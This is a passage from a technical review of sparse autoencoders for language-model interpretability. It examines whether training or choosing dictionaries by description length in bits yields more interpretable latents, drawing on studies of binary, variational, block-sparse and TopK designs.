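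The same test on activations from Pythia-160M gave the opposite result, with 63% agreement for the encoders and 40% for the search. A training penalty that kept directions used on the same input closer to perpendicular raised the search's agreement to 47%, which suggests that overlapping directions caused part of the ambiguity. But the penalty lowered the encoders' agreement to 53%.

The dictionary chosen by description length can also depend on the encoder. On the synthetic data, replacing the usual encoder with one that refines its code in five steps reduced the error from 0.318 to 0.001 at the same width and number of active latents. An error tolerance between these values would rule out the SAE with the usual encoder, even though the search had shown that its dictionary was largely sound.

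## Training dictionaries for short codes

Choosing an SAE by description length requires first training a set of them at different widths and sparsities, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge can take a lot of compute. They suggest adding the entropy of the code to the training loss, so that a single run would optimize directly for short codes.

### Why bits are hard to train on

Training follows gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. Such changes rarely alter a count of bits. For example, if we round strengths to steps of 0.5, raising a latent's strength from 3.9 to 4.0 leaves it in the same bin of the histogram, so the entropy stays the same. Just above 4.25, it moves to the next bin and the entropy changes abruptly. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it is for L0.

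Entropy also depends on the whole dataset. If a latent fires with probability $p$, one more firing adds about $\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$ bits. That is 13.3 bits for a latent that fires on 1 input in 10,000, but only 3.2 bits for one that fires on 1 in 10. Minimizing entropy during training therefore requires an estimate of every latent's firing rate, while an L0 penalty weights all firings equally.

A straight-through estimator works around the missing gradient. The network computes its output with the rounded or on-off values, but computes gradients as if a smooth function had produced those values.

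Alternatively, one can fix a probability distribution for the strengths in advance, called a prior. The length of each strength's code word is then a smooth function of the strength. The old penalty on the sum of strengths corresponds to an exponential prior, but it covers only part of the code because it doesn't depend on how many latents there are to choose from.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets a loss with three terms as a description length. Squared error represents the bits that encode the error, and the sum of strengths represents the bits for the code. The third term penalizes each direction's largest strength in the data, and represents the bits needed to add that direction to the dictionary. It counts each direction once, however often the direction is active, much as the sender transmits it only once.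 The match is loose, because the penalty grows with a direction's largest strength but the number of bits needed to send the direction does not.

Adding noise to a latent's strength during training is another smooth substitute for rounding. The decoder cannot use differences in strength smaller than the noise, and the loss can penalize the encoder for keeping the noise small.

### Latents that are only on or off

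Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid histograms of strengths altogether in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Their latents are either 0 or 1, so a single number, the firing rate $p_i$, determines each latent's entropy. The loss is

$$\text{error}+\alpha_e\sum_i h(p_i)+\alpha_c\sum_{i\neq j}\big|\mathrm{cov}(z_i,z_j)\big|$$

where $h$ is the entropy of an on-off latent and the firing rates come from batches of 512 activations. For the gradient, they replace the jump from 0 to 1 with the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. The slope is steepest at the threshold, so latents that are nearly on or nearly off change most easily.

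The paper's formula includes only the $-p\log_2 p$ term of the entropy, which may be a misprint. On synthetic data built from $r$ independent coin flips, the reported entropy is close to the correct $r$ bits, but the printed formula would give about half that if each flip had its own latent.

The covariance penalty is meant to bring the sum of the separate entropies close to the entropy of the whole code. For on-off latents, zero covariance makes every pair independent, but larger groups can still be redundant. Suppose two latents fire independently, each half the time, and a third fires when exactly one of them does. All the covariances are zero and the separate entropies add up to 3 bits, but the entropy of the whole code is only 2 bits.

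The sizes of the two penalties suggest that the covariance term discourages firing in general as well as redundancy. For 8,192 independent latents that each fire on 1% of inputs, the entropies add up to about 660 bits. In a batch of 512, chance coincidences alone bring the sum of absolute covariances to nearly 13,000, and Cho and colleagues give both terms the same weight. For rare, independent latents, the covariance term is roughly twice the square of L0, so it strongly penalizes firing even without redundancy. This may explain why the trained latents rarely fire on a large share of inputs. The entropy term alone would put little pressure on latents that fire often, because an extra firing adds fewer bits when firing is already common.

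By calculation, batches of 512 also understate the entropy of a latent that fires on 1 input in 10,000 by about 30% on average.

Neither term discourages feature absorption. In the earlier example of animals and birds, turning off the "animal" latent on birds lowers the summed entropy and reduces the magnitude of the covariance between the two latents from 0.018 to 0.0016.

### The comparison with ordinary SAEs

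Cho and colleagues trained on about 6.6 million activations from each of several layers of the language models Llama 3.2-1B and 3B. Each dictionary had four times as many latents as an activation has entries. To score a latent, they collected tokens on which it ranked among the ten strongest, had GPT-4.1 describe what the tokens had in common, and then had it judge whether further tokens fitted the description. The score is the share of further tokens that GPT-4.1 judged to fit. On-off latents have no strengths to rank, so they ranked these by how far each latent departed from its average value.

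The table compares the binary autoencoder with the TopK SAE, which keeps 15 latents per token. A latent counts as used if it was among the ten strongest latents on enough tokens to be scored.

| Model and layer | Error, binary / TopK | Latents used, binary / TopK | Average score, binary / TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 0.004 / 0.002 | 3,012 / 3,531 | 0.439 / 0.445 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 0.006 / 0.004 | 4,675 / 3,179 | 0.394 / 0.461 |
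| 1B, layer 11 | 0.01 / 0.008 | 5,464 / 3,417 | 0.382 / 0.452 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 6,120 / 2,702 | 0.323 / 0.418 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 9,308 / 3,234 | 0.348 / 0.425 |

The binary autoencoder uses more latents at every layer except layer 5, but it has a lower average score and a higher error in every row. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to latents that are hard to describe from tokens alone, such as one that fires on word fragments ending in "em".

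They also report that the binary autoencoder scores best after they drop its weakest latents. At layer 11, its best 3,500 latents average 0.574. But they did not drop any latents from the other SAEs. We can calculate from the published figures that removing only the TopK latents that scored zero leaves 2,684, which average 0.575. The binary autoencoder therefore has more describable latents than TopK, but they are no easier to describe.

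These results don't establish whether the entropy penalty caused the difference, because the designs differ in other ways too. Cho and colleagues varied the penalties in a storage test that kept only the positions of latents in an unusual state. Multiplying both penalty weights by 100 reduced the stored size, including the model, by 5% to 34% depending on the layer. It also made the reconstructions match the direction of the originals less closely, with cosine similarity falling from 0.86 to 0.82 at layer 14.

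It is also unclear which design needs fewer bits at equal error. The TopK code takes about 260 bits per token when stored as an unordered set of active features with 7-bit strengths. Cho and colleagues give no L0 or entropy for the binary autoencoders in the comparison. In a separate experiment on single text positions, the entropies of their binary codes stayed below 700 bits, but this is only an upper limit.

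### What the strengths were for

Dropping the strengths saves several bits on every firing and means the bit count no longer depends on a choice of precision. This works well for concepts that are simply present or absent.

A concept that comes in degrees needs several on-off latents. They might share one direction at different lengths, so that their sum approximates the concept's strength. Finding that strength then requires reading the latents together, which conflicts with the aim of understanding them one at a time. Cho and colleagues suspect that this splitting explains why their autoencoder uses more latents in later layers, where they expect more continuous concepts. If so, some of the extra latents in the table come from splitting rather than from additional concepts.

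One compromise gives each direction up to four on-off latents, which are read as the digits of a binary number. At layer 11, going from one digit to three reduced the error from 0.011 to 0.007 and the number of directions in use from 5,464 to 3,023, fewer than the TopK SAE uses. With a smaller version of GPT-4.1 as the judge, the average score rose from 0.360 to 0.391, compared with 0.440 for TopK.

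However, the entropy penalty still treats every digit as a separate latent. Suppose a direction is active on 1% of inputs and its strength is spread evenly over the seven nonzero values that three digits allow. Its entropy is 0.109 bits per input, but coding the three digits separately takes 0.152 bits because they tend to be on at the same time. The covariance term also penalises digits that are on together, so the loss discourages writing a direction's strength with several digits at once, even when that is the natural way to write it.

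### Variational losses as code lengths

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) limit information with noise. The encoder gives each latent a mean $\mu$ and a noise level $\sigma$, and the decoder receives a random draw from the Gaussian they define. The loss has one term for reconstruction and another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for the distance between this Gaussian and a fixed prior, normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In bits, the KL term for one latent is

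$$\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

This is the average number of bits needed to send the draw to someone who knows the prior. It leaves out the bits that only specify the noise, since the sender can use the random choice to carry other data. A latent with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ takes no bits because the receiver could have drawn it without any message. A latent with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$ takes 3.3 bits, and halving its noise adds about one more, as an extra bit of precision halves the rounding step.

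The reconstruction term encodes the error as Gaussian noise with variance $\gamma$. If training also learns $\gamma$, the best value is the mean squared error per entry. Up to a constant, the term then equals the earlier formula for coding the error, so nobody has to choose a tolerance.

Two studies from 2025 applied the variational approach to sparse dictionaries, with opposite results. Baker and Li concluded in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* that it does not improve on existing SAEs. Lu, Zhu and colleagues reported sparser and more accurate codes in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*.

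### Noise and the choice of latents

Baker and Li added the KL term to TopK SAEs with 2,048 latents, of which 256 are active, for the small language model Pythia-70M. One version fixes $\sigma$ at 1 and draws no noise. The KL term then reduces to half the sum of squared means, an ordinary penalty on large strengths. After they matched details such as the initial weights, this version performed like a TopK SAE with that penalty.

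A penalty on squared latent strengths has little to do with short codes. If one latent carries a direction with strength $c$, the penalty is proportional to $c^2$. Replacing it with two duplicate latents of strength $c/2$ each halves the total penalty, although the sender would have to transmit two identities and two strengths.

When Baker and Li sampled the noise, the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329. Setting the weight of the KL term to zero recovered only 0.022 of this, so the noise itself caused most of the drop. TopK selects latents after the noise has changed their strengths, and the weakest selected latent is normally only slightly stronger than the next one. Even the smallest noise they allowed was at least 80 times as large as the typical gap between the two. In one trained SAE, 71% of the selected latents would not have been selected without noise.

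A silent latent adds no bits to the code only if its value is pure noise. With 256 latents in use, about 1,800 would be silent, and roughly 280 of these would exceed a strength of 1 by chance on any input. They would compete with informative latents for the 256 places.

Lu and colleagues use each latent's noise level, $\sigma$, to decide whether it is active. They multiply each draw by $1-\sigma$ before it reaches the decoder, so a latent with $\sigma$ near 1 is almost switched off and one with $\sigma$ near 0 passes through nearly unchanged. In an ordinary VAE with a linear decoder, a latent that is inactive on some inputs would add noise to their reconstructions. Training then shrinks the latent's direction to zero, which makes it useless on every input. Multiplying by $1-\sigma$ suppresses this noise, so different inputs can use different latents.

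They tested the design on activations from a Pythia model, among other data:

| Method | Error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on the sum of strengths | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAE with the gate | 39.5 | 22.5 |

All dictionaries had 300 latents. If the published L0 is accurate and each strength takes 7 bits, the gated VAE's code takes about 270 bits as an unordered set, compared with about 350 for the TopK SAE, and its error is also lower. The gated VAE had a similar advantage on text embeddings, but a much smaller one on two sets of small images.

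The two verdicts are compatible because the studies tested different designs. Baker and Li's noise disturbs the selection of latents, while in Lu and colleagues' design the noise level determines which latents are selected. But the favourable result comes from a dictionary with fewer latents than the activation's 512 entries, and SAEs for interpretability are usually many times wider than the activation. Lu and colleagues also say that explaining language models is well outside their scope, so they did not examine what the latents represent. Baker and Li ran two SAEBench tests of how cleanly one can remove a concept, on a single pair of SAEs without sampling noise. After they reduced the ordinary SAE to the same number of live latents as the variational SAE, one test favoured the variational SAE and the other favoured the ordinary one.

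### Which part of the count each loss covers

The binary autoencoder's entropy term covers the full count for its own on-off code, because there are no strengths to send. When each direction has several digits, the term covers both which directions are active and how strongly, but it counts some of the information twice.

The loss used by Lu and colleagues counts the bits needed to encode the strengths of the active latents, but not the bits needed to identify which latents are active. When the error is small, each active latent adds about $\frac12\log_2(1/\gamma)$ bits and a silent one adds almost nothing. The decoder receives the identities through $\sigma$, which the loss does not count. Lu and colleagues rule out feeding $\sigma$ to the decoder as a separate input, because the decoder could then reconstruct the activation from $\sigma$ alone. The gate prevents this but still passes on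 which latents are active. In their experiment, the loss therefore omits about 110 bits per activation. At the size of the GPT-2 example it would omit 647 of 1,102 bits, including all those that grow with the dictionary's width, so it would not penalise unnecessary width.

Baker and Li's version without noise measures neither part. With noise, the KL term in principle covers both, since a receiver could identify the strongest latents from the noisy values. But the SAE then reconstructs too poorly for the code to be useful.

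Selecting directions in groups also saves identity bits. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares block-sparse dictionaries with SAEs by description length and finds the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. Naming one of 8,000 blocks of three takes 13 bits, while naming three separate latents out of 24,000 takes almost 44. Larger blocks reduce the error further but require more strengths per active block. The paper does not appear to use description length as the training loss.

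Baker and Li suggest moving the noise into the decision whether a latent fires, or using a "spike-and-slab" prior, under which a latent is exactly zero with a certain probability and otherwise has a variable strength. With such a prior, the code length would include the bits for both which latents fire and how strongly. If every latent in the GPT-2 example has a 0.26% prior probability of being active, each active latent adds 8.6 bits for its identity and the silent ones add 94 bits in total. The total before counting the strengths is 652 bits, the same as coding the latents separately with equal firing rates. Learning a separate probability for each latent would turn this into the sum of individual entropies that Ayonrinde and colleagues use to compare finished SAEs.

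## Whether shorter codes are more interpretable

Training an SAE for a short code helps interpretability only if short codes are made of latents that people can understand. Encouragingly, the latents selected for handwritten digits looked like strokes, but nobody has rated their interpretability. Tommaso Mencattini, Francesco Montagna and Francesco Locatello argue in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that codes are often short and accurate because their latents mix concepts.

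### The case for compression

Suppose a network builds each activation by adding up a few of many concepts, and each concept recurs in many combinations. A dictionary with one latent per concept can describe all the combinations, including new ones, by reusing the same directions. A dictionary with one latent per combination needs far more latents, most of which rarely fire. In the earlier example with four of 64 concepts, the two dictionaries give codes of the same length, but the dictionary of combinations itself takes about 10,000 times as many bits to send.

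The argument is strongest if the concepts occur independently. Suppose each concept is either on or off, and the dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly. It then needs at least as many bits per input as the entropy of the activations. A dictionary with one latent per concept reaches that minimum even when each latent is coded separately, because knowing whether one concept is present doesn't help predict another. Other dictionaries can match this but not beat it. By contrast, L0 favoured an extra latent for the pair in the two-concept calculation, even when the concepts were independent.

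Independent variation in strength also helps separate two concepts, because one latent cannot represent both unless the allowed reconstruction error is large. So if the activations have independent, reusable causes, and only a few are active at a time, the shortest additive code should recover them.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a condition that the latents of an optimal dictionary must satisfy when training penalizes the sum of their strengths. Latents satisfy it easily if turning one off leaves the others free to take their full range of strengths. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", can also satisfy it. But a latent that fires only while another is active is never optimal, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a "bird" latent and an "animal" latent that fires on all animals. The result concerns strengths rather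 than bits, although the earlier calculation with separate coding led to the same preference.

Dorrell also checked the condition on real SAEs. The SAEs satisfied it on their training data and failed it increasingly as the test data became less similar to that data. The optimal dictionary therefore depends on the text as well as the network. A dictionary chosen by description length must also depend on the text, since the firing rates that determine the code lengths come from it.

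An explanation that is concise in the sense of *Evaluating Explanations*, meaning that it encodes the latents in few bits, also gives the reader less to take in. But it is useful only if the individual latents mean something, and the bit count doesn't measure that.

### The case against

Mencattini and colleagues start from a problem in image compression. A compressed image can take few bits and have a small average error and still look bad, so researchers in that field measure visual quality separately. They propose doing the same for SAEs, with polysemanticity as the third measure next to L0 and reconstruction error. If $d_1,\dots,d_m$ are the dictionary's directions and $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the directions of the true concepts, it is

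$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(d_i,v_\ell)\Big)$$

A latent that points along a single concept contributes 0. An equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5, and an equal mixture of four contributes 0.75.

The measure depends only on the directions of the latents. A dictionary consisting only of 100 copies of one latent can score a perfect 0, as Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge when they distinguish polysemanticity from overall quality. The measure also detects absorption only partly. It counts a "bird" latent that includes the animal direction as a mixture, but not an "animal" latent that doesn't activate on birds, because that latent still points exactly along "animal".

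Their first theorem concerns the lowest L0 that any SAE can reach with an error of at most $D_0$ and a polysemanticity of at most $P_0$:

$$R^*(D_0,P_0)=\inf\{R(\theta): D(\theta)\le D_0,\ P(\theta)\le P_0\}$$

Here $\theta$ is an SAE, and $R$, $D$ and $P$ are its L0, error and polysemanticity. According to the theorem, lowering $P_0$ can never lower $R^*$, because every SAE that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one and was therefore already available.

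This proof doesn't depend on how we measure length, so it holds for bits as well as L0. It doesn't depend on what $P$ means either, so the theorem would still hold if we instead limited a random number assigned to each SAE. Mencattini and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that an SAE with equal error and less polysemanticity "must pay for it" with a higher L0. But the theorem shows only that the best L0 cannot improve under a stricter limit, and it may stay the same.

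### The size of the cost

To show that the cost can be positive, Mencattini and colleagues make stronger assumptions. The concepts have perpendicular directions and are either absent or present with strength 1. The SAE has no offsets, and each latent writes a plain sum of one or more concepts. For a monosemantic SAE that never reports an absent concept, it follows that

$$\text{error}+L_0=\text{expected number of active concepts}$$

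Each concept present in an input either has an active latent, which adds 1 to L0, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error. If inputs contain three concepts on average and the SAE has an L0 of 2, its squared error must average 1.

A polysemantic SAE can reconstruct the same inputs equally well with a lower L0. Suppose two concepts always occur together, on half of all inputs, and nothing else occurs. One latent for their sum reconstructs everything with an L0 of 0.5, while a monosemantic SAE needs an L0 of 1, the expected number of active concepts. The second theorem generalises this. If the best SAE at a given L0 is polysemantic, a monosemantic SAE with the same or lower error needs a higher L0.

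Mencattini and colleagues then work out which dictionaries have the lowest error when there are three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$, but only two latents. The best monosemantic dictionary covers the two most common concepts, say $j$ and $k$, and ignores $i$. Alternatively, one latent can write $i$ and $j$ together, firing only when both are present, while the other still covers $k$. If both latents may be active at once, this second dictionary has the lower error when

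$$p_{ij}+p_{ijk}>p_j+p_{jk}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that exactly the listed concepts occur. The left side is the probability that $j$ occurs with $i$, and the right side is the probability that it occurs without $i$. The inequality therefore has a simple meaning, which the paper doesn't spell out: merging wins if more than half of the inputs with $j$ also contain $i$.

If only one latent may be active, the term $p_{jk}$ drops out and merging more easily gives the shorter code. The monosemantic dictionary can then represent only one of the two features on inputs that contain both $j$ and $k$, so it loses its advantage on those inputs.

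Other inequalities cover dictionaries that split a concept, with one latent for $i$ and $j$ together and another for $j$ alone. With both latents allowed to be active, this beats the monosemantic dictionary when

$$p_{ij}>p_k+p_{ik}+p_{jk}$$

Here the SAE drops $k$ altogether, so inputs with just $i$ and $j$ must be more common than inputs where $k$ occurs without both of the others. Splitting can therefore occur in a narrow dictionary, although researchers usually associate it with wide ones.

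Mencattini and colleagues conclude that the important quantity is how often concepts occur together, not their correlation. Under the rule for merging, if $i$ and $j$ each occur on 60% of inputs independently, their correlation is zero, but merging shortens the code because 60% of the inputs with $j$ contain $i$. If each occurs on 1% of inputs and both on 0.4%, the correlation is about 0.39, but merging lengthens the code because only 40% of the inputs with $j$ contain $i$.

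This contrast holds only when there are too few latents. If every concept has a latent and there is room for one more, correlation affects the bit count, because an extra latent for a pair of rare on-off concepts saves bits only if the concepts occur together much more often than chance, as calculated earlier.

The theory was tested with TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions. The SAEs were allowed between one and eight active latents and trained with a penalty on polysemanticity at several strengths, using seven seeds. Tightening the limit on any one of the three measures worsened the achievable values of the other two.

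But the simulation breaks the theory's main assumption, because 20 directions cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions. Overlap alone can make clean directions reconstruct badly. Concepts also rarely occurred together, with about 0.6 active per sample on average. If they were equally common and independent, only about 12% of samples would contain two or more. Part of the tradeoff in this simulation may therefore come from overlapping directions rather than co-occurrence.

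### Bits instead of active latents

The first theorem still holds when code length is measured in bits instead of L0, but the change can affect how much longer a monosemantic code is than the shortest one. For independent on-off concepts and enough latents, the difference is positive in L0 but zero in bits, because one latent per concept already gives the shortest lossless code in bits. Some of the conflict between short codes and monosemantic latents therefore comes from using L0 as the length.

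At the other extreme, suppose two concepts always occur together with the same strength. If latents are coded separately, two latents take twice as many bits as one merged latent, including the bits for their strengths. For a pair that occurs on 10% of inputs, the on-off part takes 0.938 bits with two latents and 0.469 with one. Merging them also leaves one fewer direction to send in the dictionary. A joint code would take 0.469 bits for the on-off part in either case, so the whole difference in the length of the latents' code comes from coding them separately.

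Merging is not obviously a mistake here. The activations contain only the sum of the two directions, so no method could determine from them alone that there were two. The merged latent still has a polysemanticity of 0.5, because the measure uses a list of concepts that cannot be recovered from the data. Merging could be a mistake if later layers use the two directions separately, or if they occur separately in other text. For example, if every French text in a dataset is a poem, one latent can cover both "French" and "poetry", but it will misdescribe a French news report.

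Counting bits doesn't prevent merging in a dictionary that is too narrow, either. In the example with independent concepts that each occur on 60% of inputs, the merged latent fires on 36% of inputs and takes 0.943 bits, while a latent for $j$ alone takes 0.971 bits. The merged latent also has the lower error. The case for compression therefore holds only if the dictionary is wide enough for all the concepts, which nobody can confirm for a language model.

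According to the paper, reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or error requires changing the training data, not the architecture or training method. This holds only for a fixed set of possible SAEs and the chosen measure of description length. A wider dictionary can lower the error that monosemantic latents leave, and measuring that length in bits can remove the reward for combining some features.

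### An audit of interpretability scores

$P$ cannot be computed for a language model because nobody knows the model's true concepts. Researchers use other scores instead, and Mencattini and colleagues propose a way to check them. They reason that a score that tracks polysemanticity should get worse as the limits on L0 and error get tighter. They applied two tests to nine scores that Karvonen and colleagues had published for SAEs trained on Gemma activations.

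The first test uses pairs of SAEs in which one is no higher than the other on both L0 and error, and lower on at least one. The theory is supposed to predict that this SAE is more polysemantic. $V$ is the share of pairs in which the score ranks this SAE as less polysemantic. A perfect score has $V=0$, and guessing gives $V=0.5$.

The second test ranks all the SAEs together by L0 and by error, adds the two ranks, and correlates the sum with the score. The correlation $\rho$ is near +1 if polysemanticity falls steadily as the limits loosen, near 0 if there is no trend, and negative if polysemanticity rises.

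| Score | $V$, TopK | $\rho$, TopK | $V$, ReLU | $\rho$, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | −0.54 | 0.79 | −0.43 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

The other four scores have a $V$ between 0.52 and 0.73 for TopK SAEs. Only absorption, splitting and sparse probing (detecting labelled properties from a few latents) lean in the predicted direction on both tests, and they do so only for TopK. Absorption is barely better than guessing on the first test. Automated interpretability does worst, although it uses by far the most resources of the nine. For this score, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains, a language model writes a description of a latent from examples and then uses it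 to predict which new sequences activate the latent. The score reflects how often the predictions are right.

The audit doesn't establish Mencattini and colleagues' claim that automated interpretability may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity, because the theorem makes no prediction about individual trained SAEs. Suppose SAE A has an L0 of 50 and an error of 0.20, and SAE B has an L0 of 60 and an error of 0.25. If B's values are taken as upper limits, A also satisfies them, so the lowest polysemanticity possible within those limits is at most A's. If A is less polysemantic than B, then B is not the least polysemantic SAE within its limits, and the theorem still holds.

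The same reasoning applies to any score and any pair, so no audit result could contradict the theorem. $V$ tests the additional assumption that trained SAEs come close to the lowest polysemanticity possible at their L0 and error, although ordinary training doesn't aim to minimize polysemanticity.

At a fixed width and with the same design, fewer active latents normally mean more error. Since A beats B on both measures, it probably has some other advantage, such as more latents or better training, which could also make its latents cleaner. Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs have lower error and more accurate descriptions.

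Read this way, a $V$ of 0.89 is mild evidence for compression. In about nine of ten pairs, the SAE that was at least as good on both L0 and error also had latents that a language model could describe better. This doesn't show that its code was shorter in bits. At 7 bits per strength, an active latent takes 19 bits in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 23 bits in one of 65,536. If that SAE has the larger of these dictionaries and the other SAE has the smaller, its code is shorter by the simple bound only if its L0 is at least 17% lower.

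One could test the audit's assumption by training SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, computing each SAE's true polysemanticity, and finding the $V$ of that measure. If it were near 0.5 or above, a high $V$ could not count against a score. Mencattini and colleagues have the necessary numbers from their 20-concept simulation but don't report this check.

According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), average automated interpretability scores obscure the difference between SAEs trained on a real language model and SAEs trained on one with randomised weights. An SAE trained on a randomised network can still have latents that fire on a single token, and those are easy to describe. A high average can therefore come from latents that reveal little about what the network has learned.

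The usual scores can also miss errors about activation strength. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this on 80 synthetic latents, comparing a correct explanation of each with one that swapped the high- and medium-activation inputs. Under scoring methods that consider only whether the latent fired, the correct explanation scored higher for at most 22 latents. When the judge instead ranked three examples by activation strength, the correct explanation scored higher for all 80. This matters for description length because activation strengths make up a large part of the code.

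### Evidence from sparsity, strengths and common latents

No published work appears to have measured both description length and interpretability on the same SAEs and tested whether one predicts the other. Bricken and colleagues came closest. They found that total information did not generally correspond to how interpretable their latents seemed, but they did not hold reconstruction error constant.

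Sparser codes often get better interpretability scores. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that compares how latents respond to contrasting texts, reports a consistent negative correlation between interpretability and "sparsity". Here "sparsity" probably means the number of active latents, since the benchmark subtracts it as a penalty. If so, *CE-Bench* would be a poor test of description length, because a code with fewer active latents would score better partly by definition.

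Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their scores correlate strongly with sparsity, and recommend comparing SAEs at several values of L0 between 20 and 200. Description length also depends strongly on sparsity. Increasing the dictionary from 4,096 to 65,536 latents at a fixed L0 lengthens the simple bound by 21%, while increasing L0 from 20 to 200 multiplies it by ten. In a collection of SAEs spanning these ranges, description length would be nearly proportional to L0, so a correlation with interpretability would provide almost no evidence about the value of counting bits.

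Setting every active latent to 1 removes the need to encode its strength, which shortens the code in a way that L0 doesn't measure. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* for skip-transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. With 32 active latents and 7 bits per strength, the code is 224 bits shorter per token.

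Quirke and colleagues hoped that on-off latents would stop networks from encoding uninterpretable information in the exact strengths of activations. One ordinary latent in the small language model SmolLM2-135M, for example, fired strongly on comments in program code and weakly in all sorts of contexts. They sampled 100 latents from each of four layers, had a language model describe them, and tested whether the descriptions could identify the tokens on which the latents fired. On-off latents scored higher on average than ordinary ones when each latent counted equally, but slightly lower when latents were weighted by how often they fired. Replacing the layer's output with the prediction from on-off latents also damaged the language model more than using the prediction from ordinary ones.

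The difference between the two averages came from latents that fired very often. Some on-off latents fired on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, while no ordinary latent fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once stored in weak activations had moved into these latents. Cho and colleagues also found their on-off latents no easier to describe than those of an ordinary SAE.

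Measuring description length by entropy penalizes latents that fire often only lightly. An on-off latent takes 2 bits per firing if it fires on half of all tokens and about 8 if it fires on 1%, while L0 counts every firing equally. If uninterpretable information tends to collect in latents that fire often, description length therefore discourages it less than L0 does.

Zhang and Wang found a related pattern in more than 600 SAEs. They wanted to define a good dictionary before choosing how to score it. In their framework, called atomic interpretable units, latents and concepts should ideally match one to one, which leads to four requirements: no duplicates, no missing concepts, no mixed latents and no dead ones. They add a fifth requirement, measured by L0 rather than in bits, that few latents should be active on any input, because nobody could use an explanation with a thousand terms.

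Zhang and Wang also measure each latent's dominance, which is its average share of the total strength on an input. In the strength-ordering test, the judge put all three examples in the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. The gap is small, and SAEs with JumpReLU or gated designs did not show it clearly, but it remained when they compared latents with similar firing rates. In 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data, the dominant latents also matched single known concepts less well.

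Sparser SAEs tended to concentrate more of their activity in a few latents. In GPT-2 small, this was true for 17 of 18 combinations of width and design. A lower L0 might therefore partly reflect heavier reliance on a few broad latents. The bit count is only a weak check on this, since doubling a latent's typical strength adds about one bit per firing at the same step width.

Description length does help with another defect in their results. Dominant latents had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. Some near-duplicates had nearly the same direction but fired in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only seven times together. Adding either direction to the activation changed the model's predictions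 similarly.

L0 doesn't penalise keeping two similar directions separate, because usually only one of them is active. Description length does, but only slightly, since specifying which one fired takes about 0.6 bits per firing at these frequencies. Merging them would also add error. The cosine between them is 0.74, so a single direction halfway between them would lose about 13% of the squared length of each. With a strict error tolerance, minimising description length might well mean keeping both.

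### Results with better or known concepts

The closest thing to a direct test is *Structuring Sparsity*, a vision paper that measures both description length and the usefulness of single latents, though in separate experiments. Its dictionaries for the image model DINOv3 activate directions in blocks, which is useful if a concept needs several numbers to describe it. For example, a curve's orientation returns to its starting value as the curve rotates, so it doesn't fit on one direction.

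The bit count covers the active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary. With a tolerance of 20% of the variance, blocks took fewer bits than single directions at every width and sparsity tested. In a separate test, the researchers looked for the block that best detected each ImageNet class, such as a breed of dog, and blocks did better than single latents at every sparsity.

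The dictionaries with shorter descriptions also had more useful units. However, detection kept improving as blocks grew, while the description was shortest with two to four directions per block, so the best block size might depend on the measure. A larger block also has more numbers, which could help it detect a class without making it easier to understand.

The same work includes a test on synthetic data made of single directions, circles, spheres and other shapes. The block dictionaries recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each known part, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53%. The researchers included parts with several dimensions, which gave the blocks an advantage. They did not report description lengths for this test.

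Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a larger test with known concepts in *SynthSAEBench*. They generated 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 concepts, of which 34 are active on average. Some concepts are correlated, and two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a child can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings. They trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45.

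Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched latents to concepts and measured how closely their directions agreed and how well each latent detected its concept. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, despite poor reconstructions. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed better without learning the true concepts. They attribute this to overlaps between concepts, which a flexible encoder can exploit to reduce reconstruction error.

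This counts against selecting dictionaries by description length and reconstruction error. At 34 active latents and 7 bits per strength, the simple bound gives every design 646 bits, so the criterion would choose the design with the smaller error over the one with better latents. The codes might differ in entropy, but *SynthSAEBench* reports L0 rather than bits.

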